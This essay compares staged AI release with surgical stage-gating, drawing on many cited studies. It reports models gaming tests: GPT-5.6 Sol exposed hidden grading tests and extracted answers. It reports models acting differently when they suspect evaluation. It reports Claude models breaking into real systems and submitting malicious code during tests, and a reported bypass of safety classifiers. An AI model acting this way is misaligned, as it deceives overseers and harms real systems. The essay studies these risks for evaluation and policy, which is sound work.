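Estimates of ability made before release can also vary widely, even for one model on one set of tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened the preview. METR tries to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The Transformer newsletter article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

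GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had run on the same agent software. On one task, its trial submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to grade the work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
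|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

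METR's usual rule was in place before it saw the results, so a gate would naturally have used the 11.3-hour figure. That figure is a reasonable guide to how well the model does honest work. But a model's ability to escape its restrictions includes skill at finding loopholes, which the usual rule counts as failure.

In the end, METR relied instead on further test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That is probably right, but a trend is a poor way to detect the first model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

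### When a model recognises a test

Testers have a further problem if a model behaves differently when it is being watched. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96 per cent of runs of one of those tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

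A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would have done anyway. Testers could check by comparing the runs in which the model raised the question with those in which it did not. If the model raised it in 96 per cent of runs, a test of 500 runs would leave only 20 in the second group, which is hardly enough for a comparison. Those 20 would probably be unusual in other ways too, and the model might have recognised the test in some of them without writing it down.

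Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect. Cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped something the model chose to do. The judge found this in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

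A small experiment on a related model suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a tester whose purpose was obvious would have seen Fable 5.2 cheat about a fifth as often as it did without the added line.

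Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but performance rose substantially when the model was correctly told the test's purpose and fell substantially when it was told the wrong purpose. The models that most often misjudged the purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

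This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at what the test was measuring. If so, testers need to know both whether a model detects a test and what it infers the test is measuring. A score, good or bad, isn't reliable until someone has compared it with the model's behaviour in real use. OpenAI has started to track the difference between test results and real use directly, and replaying old conversations also makes a test harder to recognise.

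Testers who study the same incident can still disagree about it. After the July test, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differed over why newer models had behaved better. Better training would be a reassuring explanation, but if the newer models had noticed they were being tested, their good behaviour might not last outside the test.

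Surgery has a mild version of this problem, because surgeons may take more care when they know someone is recording their results. But a patient's body heals the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial.

### An odd habit traced afterwards

Some faults are found only because people notice something strange. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was investigating the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This did not seem alarming, and the company investigated further only when mentions of the creatures became even more common with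 GPT-5.4.

The second investigation found a clue in the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose. That style produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 80 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training answers that contained the words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with the words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked.

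This did not explain why goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen the Nerdy style. OpenAI found that as the words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. It believes the words spread further when it used model-written answers as examples for later training. Many of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins.

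OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the words.

Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a reward could spread a harmful habit in the same way, and a company that tests each model separately might not realise that the fault came from an earlier model. Nobody would have thought to test for goblins before release. Users and staff noticed them because the word is so conspicuous. They could much more easily miss a slight tendency to agree with people or to leave out bad news.

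### Is testing catching up?

Developers can fairly reply that their tests are improving and that most late findings are trivial. In its July system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed how results changed with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. It also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep searching after release. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report faults like these, it would probably also detect more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

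Developers also have records they can search for earlier faults, whereas no surgeon can go back and examine every operation of the past year. In July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests had been misconfigured. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth case, which came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

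The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The evidence therefore existed before release, but the company took about seven months to find it. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant set.

AI systems may also be getting harder to test as fast as testing methods improve. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them.

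Most late findings are probably minor. Most complications that surgeons record are also minor, but surgeons keep registries for the few that are serious. A hundred harmless oddities like the goblins are weak evidence of how bad the next discovery could be, especially if it concerns an ability rather than a habit.

### A pass that expires

If a model can become more capable without itself being changed, passing a gate is only provisional. Besides the configuration, the result should specify the agent software, the number of attempts and the largest computing budget the testers tried. For example, a later tester can check the claim that a model "could not complete the attack in five attempts of 50 million tokens each, and had stopped improving by 20 million", but "could not complete the attack" means little by itself. If the model was still improving when the testers reached their largest budget,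 the developer should treat the score as a minimum.

New tools call for new tests, as new weights do, but a developer can plan those tests only for tools it adds itself. Outsiders who write better agent software don't have to tell the developer. Falling computing prices can also make a model more dangerous after release. If the cost of computing halved every year, an attack that was too expensive for a criminal today would cost an eighth as much in three years. A developer should therefore repeat its hazard tests at fixed intervals, using the best publicly available tools, for as long as it sells the model. Repeating them after a serious jailbreak would also show how much dangerous capability the safeguards had been blocking.

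Retesting costs money, and much of it would find nothing new. Developers could limit the cost by repeating only the tests in which the model had come close to a dangerous threshold or was still improving at the largest budget. A model that failed every step of a simulated attack, however long it ran, would need less attention than one that completed 28 of 32 steps.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond to a bad result by removing a tool, limiting computing time or strengthening a filter. Before release, the developer of an open-weight model has to allow for later improvements by testing the model with more computing time and better tools than most users have now, and with cheap retraining that could remove the safeguards.

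## Learning by surgeons, by AI systems and by their users

People get more out of an unchanged model over time, partly because they learn how to use it. Surgeons also improve with practice, and stage-gating is partly meant to protect patients while they do.

### What practice is worth in surgery

Researchers at Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, the Cleveland Clinic and Wayne State University measured the learning curve for removing a cancerous prostate. *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* describes their records, which covered how severe each patient's cancer was, who operated and when any relapse occurred. When the surgeon had done only ten such operations, 17.9 per cent of patients had signs of cancer in their blood again within five years. According to *Analysis of the Learning Curve of Surgeons without Previous Experience in Laparoscopy*, the figure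 was 10.7 per cent when the surgeon had done more than 250, and further practice made little difference. The less experienced surgeons therefore had one extra recurrence for every 14 patients.

This is a good reason to start with few surgeons. If 25 surgeons operate on ten patients each, every patient has a beginner and no surgeon becomes experienced, whereas one surgeon operating on all 250 would be a beginner only for the early patients and fully experienced by the end. When more surgeons take up the operation in stage 2b, Hirst and colleagues want newcomers to have training and mentoring. They also suggest charting a running total of results from case to case, so that a bad run shows up early.

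Skill in an older operation does not always carry over to a newer one. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* describes a study of keyhole prostate removal in which surgeons with experience of the open operation had worse results than those without it. Their patients' recurrence rate was 12.3 percentage points higher.

Learning curves can also distort a trial. If surgeons who are new to one operation are compared with experts in another, the new operation will look worse than it is. In *Progress in clinical research in surgery and IDEAL*, McCulloch, Feinberg and colleagues looked for attempts to deal with this problem in two samples of 25 studies. They found such attempts in five studies from 2000–04 and 11 from 2010–14, but this apparent improvement could be due to chance.

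### A model with no beginners

An AI model does not improve with use, because its weights are set during training and answering questions does not change them. Two people may get different answers to the same question because the software chooses words partly at random, but every copy with the same weights performs equally well on average. A company may use old conversations to train its next version, and then every user gets the change at the same time.

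As a result, a model's tenth user doesn't get a less practised model than its 250th. Corrections also spread quickly. The June update that made GPT-5.5 Instant safer on self-harm reached everyone who used the model, whereas surgeons would have had to learn an equivalent improvement one at a time.

Comparing surgeons can help researchers distinguish failures of technique from effects of the disease. In patients whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate, the most experienced surgeons had cure rates close to 100 per cent. The researchers concluded that recurrences in such patients came mainly from surgical technique. Without those surgeons for comparison, their colleagues might have blamed the disease. If all copies of a developer's model perform alike, the developer can't make this comparison and may mistake a fault in the model for a limit of the technology. It can compare its model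 with a competitor's, but the two may make the same mistakes.

### Errors that coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It covered 349 models in one set of test results and 71 in another. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87 per cent, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. If this is still true of today's models, then as models improve they make fewer mistakes but are more likely to make the same ones.

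An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On 160 questions, all 37 were wrong. If each model had been wrong 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the expected number of such questions would have been about 0.02. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. If the models had guessed at random, only about eight would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. Some of this agreement may arise because many models fail on hard questions and the official answer is occasionally mistaken.

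Shared errors make a second opinion less useful. If the errors of n models have the same correlation ρ between each pair, averaging the models' estimates is only as reliable as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, nine models are about as reliable as two independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above 2.5. Someone who asks three chatbots about chest pain could therefore get the same bad advice from all three and trust it more because they agree.

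Many surgeons can also make the same mistake. McCulloch and colleagues list metal-on-metal hip resurfacing among the procedures that surgeons adopted widely without adequate research, harming patients or raising costs. But some surgeons kept using other implants, which provided a comparison. When a developer updates a model, it has no such comparison group unless it keeps some users on the old version.

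### Is the user the operator?

The user of a model may still have a learning curve. Users decide what to ask, what background to give and whether to believe the answer, and these choices affect the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows that a capable system can add little if its users do not know when to rely on it.

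Anthropic (2026) looked for a learning curve in the March edition of its Economic Index, using conversations from one week in February. Conversations with people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those with newer users. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and 4 when it also allowed for differences in model, country and type of use. Experienced users were more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds and less likely to hand it over completely, which may partly explain the gap.

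This evidence is weaker than the prostate study's. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, whereas the prostate study used blood tests. Anthropic also compared different people instead of following the same people as they gained experience. Early users may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

Organisations have to learn as well. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI.

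If experience helps users, a preview with selected partners will make a model look more useful than it will be for the public, just as a trial in which only expert surgeons operate makes an operation look better than it will be in other hands. A staged release should therefore include people who have hardly used a chatbot, and the developer should report their results separately. Frequent updates may also make some of a user's experience obsolete, much as experience with open operations did not prepare surgeons for the keyhole versions.

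Unlike a surgeon, a user who asks an AI system about their own chest pain is both the operator and the patient, and has usually had no training in either medicine or the software.

### When professionals lose skill

Relying on AI may also make professionals worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others.

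Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

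*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The patients before and after were not alike, nobody reported how long the doctors had spent looking, and there was no significant fall in the average number of adenomas found or of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind. The study was too small to rule out a fall of nearly half in advanced adenomas, so that finding is not very reassuring. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the doctors might have done worse because they were busier, as the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382.

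Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

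| Doctors | Patients with a growth found, before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. They seemed to keep some of the gain in the last phase, but their patients were also older then, and that retained gain disappeared after adjustment for such differences. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore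 looks unlikely, at least for these six.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have paid less attention when they worked without it. The Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so their attention may have had time to recover. If so, the risk is greatest in a hospital that uses AI routinely and then has to do without it for a day.

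Studies outside medicine suggest that how people use AI affects how well they learn. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help later showed weaker understanding and were worse at finding faults in code, especially if they had used the help passively. They were not significantly faster either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) distinguishes between AI that replaces mental work and AI that keeps learners engaged. Assistants that withhold the answer can prevent a loss of skill, but researchers have not yet shown that people learn better with them than without AI.

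Performance with AI is also a poor guide to performance without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three rounds, with AI available only in the second. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute and the others 3.86. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. But second-round scores overestimated how well AI users would do alone in the third round and underestimated how well the others would do.

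### Systems that keep notes

Memory features are a partial exception to the rule that a model does not learn from its caseload. The software saves facts from earlier conversations as text and gives them to the model in later ones. Some agents also write notes for themselves. For example, an agent may record that a company's accounting software rejects American-format dates, and avoid that error the next time.

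An agent that keeps notes on its work can improve with practice at one firm and not at another, even though its weights stay the same. Its first few tasks at a firm then carry some of the risk of a beginner's operations. A wrong note can also make the agent repeat a mistake until someone deletes the note. Unlike a surgeon's skill, notes can be read, corrected and copied to another office in seconds. A firm can measure how much they help by giving the agent the same tasks with and without them. Two copies of the same snapshot may behave differently once they have different notes, so testers need to record the notes as well as the snapshot.

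### Where training makes sense

Hospitals, firms and government agencies can adapt much of what surgeons do about the learning curve. These employers know which of their staff use an AI system, so they can start with a few users, train them, check their early work and compare their results. A hospital that introduces note-taking software might have a colleague check each doctor's first 50 notes against recordings. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls for education at every stage of a career and for a way to report errors such as polyps the software missed.

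Even doctors trained to use AI can be misled by its wrong advice, as they were in a trial that Sánchez also describes. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, as saying that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

Employers can at least check for a decline in unaided performance by scheduling some work without AI, as the Polish centres did. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and another 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 examinations each per period, so a hospital could detect a decline of this size across a large group of doctors but not in one.

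Deciding when junior doctors should use AI is harder. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found that AI helped junior doctors and might narrow the gap between them and their seniors. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first. That may be best for today's patients, but trainees also most need to practise finding polyps themselves. Regular sessions without AI would be a reasonable compromise, with a senior colleague present to catch any polyps the trainee misses.

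Almost none of this is practical for the general public. Nobody supervises a person who opens a chatbot at home, and a compulsory course would shut out many people who could benefit from using one. Developers can offer advice on writing better questions, but the people who most need it may never read it. Developers can do more for beginners by improving how the model handles badly worded questions, since one update would help every beginner at once. For example, the model could ask someone with chest pain about their age and other symptoms before giving advice.

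## Restricting access to vetted users

A developer cannot train every chatbot user, but it can limit some of the model's abilities to users it has vetted. Surgeons also restrict who can perform a new operation, but they do so out of concern about skill, whereas an AI developer is mostly worried about users' motives.

### Skill in surgery, trust in AI

Under IDEAL, only a few surgeons perform a new operation until the technique is stable. Hospitals also decide which operations each of their surgeons may perform. Both limits concentrate cases, so surgeons get past the learning curve sooner and ward staff learn to recognise the complications. Hospitals rarely have to consider whether a surgeon intends to harm patients.

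Vetting users for skill alone would backfire, because a skilled criminal can do more damage with a hacking model than an unskilled one. AI developers therefore check who applicants are, whom they work for and how well they protect their accounts from theft.

AI developers sometimes want proof of skill as well. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a small firm that wants to use Claude to build attack tools may need at least two testers with professional certificates. But a certificate also helps to show that the firm tests security for a living, and applicants for the lowest tier do not need one.

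An honest user can still lose control of a model. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project while AISI was using it in a safety test. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises approved users to run these models in isolated environments, but it only encourages them to turn on automatic review of risky actions. A hospital would normally require precautions like these as a condition of operating.

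### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its limited preview of Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this work.

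After about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures show how far such totals can shrink on inspection.

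| Step, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked it | 1,752 |
| The check showed that it was real | 1,587 |
| The check confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a flaw of this severity to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic, at the maintainers' request, reported without checking first. Few flaws had been fixed, partly because many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers, who are often volunteers, were also so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

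On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

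Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released a week later, are the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen questions sent to Fable 5 for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and divert some questions to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking classifiers.

Anthropic found that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered a switch to the weaker model. The burden was uneven, though, because the classifiers initially diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of life scientists while keeping the hacking safeguards on. It could therefore vet people for one ability at a time, for example by clearing a biologist to work on viruses without also vetting them for hacking.

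The drawback of sharing one model is that only the safeguards keep the public from using the restricted abilities. Before the release, outside testers invited by Anthropic attacked the classifiers for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. An outsider later reportedly got past the safeguards and so gained access to at least some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. Anthropic keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days to help it catch such attempts.

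Anthropic also had wide discretion over when to allow a general release. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards for one. On 9 June it judged that its own safeguards were strong enough. The work may have been almost finished on 2 June, but neither announcement included a score that the safeguards had to reach.

In October, Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three tiers.

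| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Users per organisation | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Identity, the nature of their work, secure accounts |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system, and building tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Also background checks and evidence of real testing work |
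| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Also why Red Team Access is not enough, in a review with the US government |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. It forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things, in all tiers. Approved users normally have to let Anthropic keep their data, and its staff can review warnings from automated monitoring. Some organisations with an exemption can use the models for internal work without data retention, so Anthropic has less to examine if something goes wrong.

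Within six months, access to Anthropic's Mythos models had widened from about 50 organisations to individual researchers who could prove their identity and pay.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and admitted many more people. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Automated identity checks do much of the vetting for individuals. OpenAI initially limited its most permissive models to a smaller group of security companies, organisations and researchers.

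By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each responded to the same kind of request. When asked to write a working attack on a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a defensive alternative. The version for vetted defenders wrote the attack but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built a tool to do that and tried it on a test service.

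The model cannot verify whether a user has permission to attack a website, so OpenAI relies on vetting users beforehand, on their legal commitments about how they will work, and on monitoring. GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse less often than GPT-5.5 without being much more capable, so vetting controlled access to a more permissive model more than to a more capable one.

In August OpenAI introduced two tiers in Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work with general models, and Daybreak Red provides models trained for security research. OpenAI measured how often models completed advanced requests, such as helping a user bypass a login. Almost all of the increase came between Blue and Red. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests, the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red completed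 95.0 per cent.

By September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. OpenAI had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do in weeks. These examples suggest the tools are useful, but the number of flaws found does not measure how many attacks the programme prevented.

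### How much time restriction buys

Keeping a model from attackers helps only until they can get something as good elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later in April, was about three months ahead of the trend, so the two models were a few months of ordinary progress apart.

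The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model is better at this work mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

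Restricting Mythos Preview probably delayed attackers more in building attacks than in finding weaknesses. The delay is still valuable because an attacker needs to do both.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. By September, OpenAI had Astra, which it rated Critical for cyberattacks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company at first blocked its use for creating attacks and planned to give trusted users more access later. A rival that catches up does not end the defenders' head start if it keeps similar safeguards.

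Open-weight models could end the protection that vetting provides, since their developers cannot vet the people who download them. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. But outsiders may be able to restore some of the lost ability with cheap retraining, so removing training data is a weaker protection than controlling access.

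Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Even if the model is not as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, its release suggests that defenders should count on a head start of months rather than years.

Restricting access for months helps only if defenders fix flaws in that time. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 confirmed serious flaws and had another 827 still to report. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw, and users then had to install the update. A browser that updates itself can be safe within days, while an old control system in a waterworks may stay vulnerable for years. A longer restriction would do little for the waterworks unless somebody also paid for engineers.

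### Who gets chosen

Ten of Glasswing's eleven launch partners were large American companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to join, and that security firms now compete partly on access to models. Selective access also let the AI companies earn money from abilities they considered too dangerous to sell openly. Fortune (2026) objected that one company was in effect deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever made.

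Access has spread abroad, but mainly on terms that favour US allies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received it in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) rules, from October, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. This is a sensible precaution against a hostile government, but it could exclude a hospital that has done nothing wrong.

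Anthropic protects many outsiders by choosing partners according to how many people depend on their software. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, for example, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no approved organisation. This way of choosing partners does nothing for software that only one hospital or utility uses.

Both companies have also committed money to helping smaller defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it hoped defenders would use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff, starting in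 the United States.

Subsidies make access cheaper, but the companies still choose who gets it. OpenAI says it wants clear, objective criteria because it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing. In October it was still making the decisions itself, with the US government helping to review the top tier. It moved Glasswing's members into that tier without a new review for current models, so early members kept an advantage over later applicants. A defender rejected by one company can apply to the other, much as a surgeon can apply to another hospital.

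### Defenders outside the list

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 members in June, at most 0.1 per cent of that number. Some open-source developers have argued that everyone would be safer if every defender could use Mythos. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also opposed limiting such systems to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says that many defenders faced high refusal rates when using the public models.

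In surgery, a patient who cannot get a new operation usually still has the old treatment, and the delay does not change how well the disease adapts or spreads. A small utility outside Glasswing may face attackers whose tools improve while it waits for access. But releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards would have given the model to those attackers too, and they would probably have put it to use faster than the utility.

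Defenders without access could still use public models to fix flaws. In three weeks, companies used one such model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. If Epoch AI is right that older models were already good at finding flaws, the excluded organisations were mostly at a disadvantage in deciding which ones to fix first.

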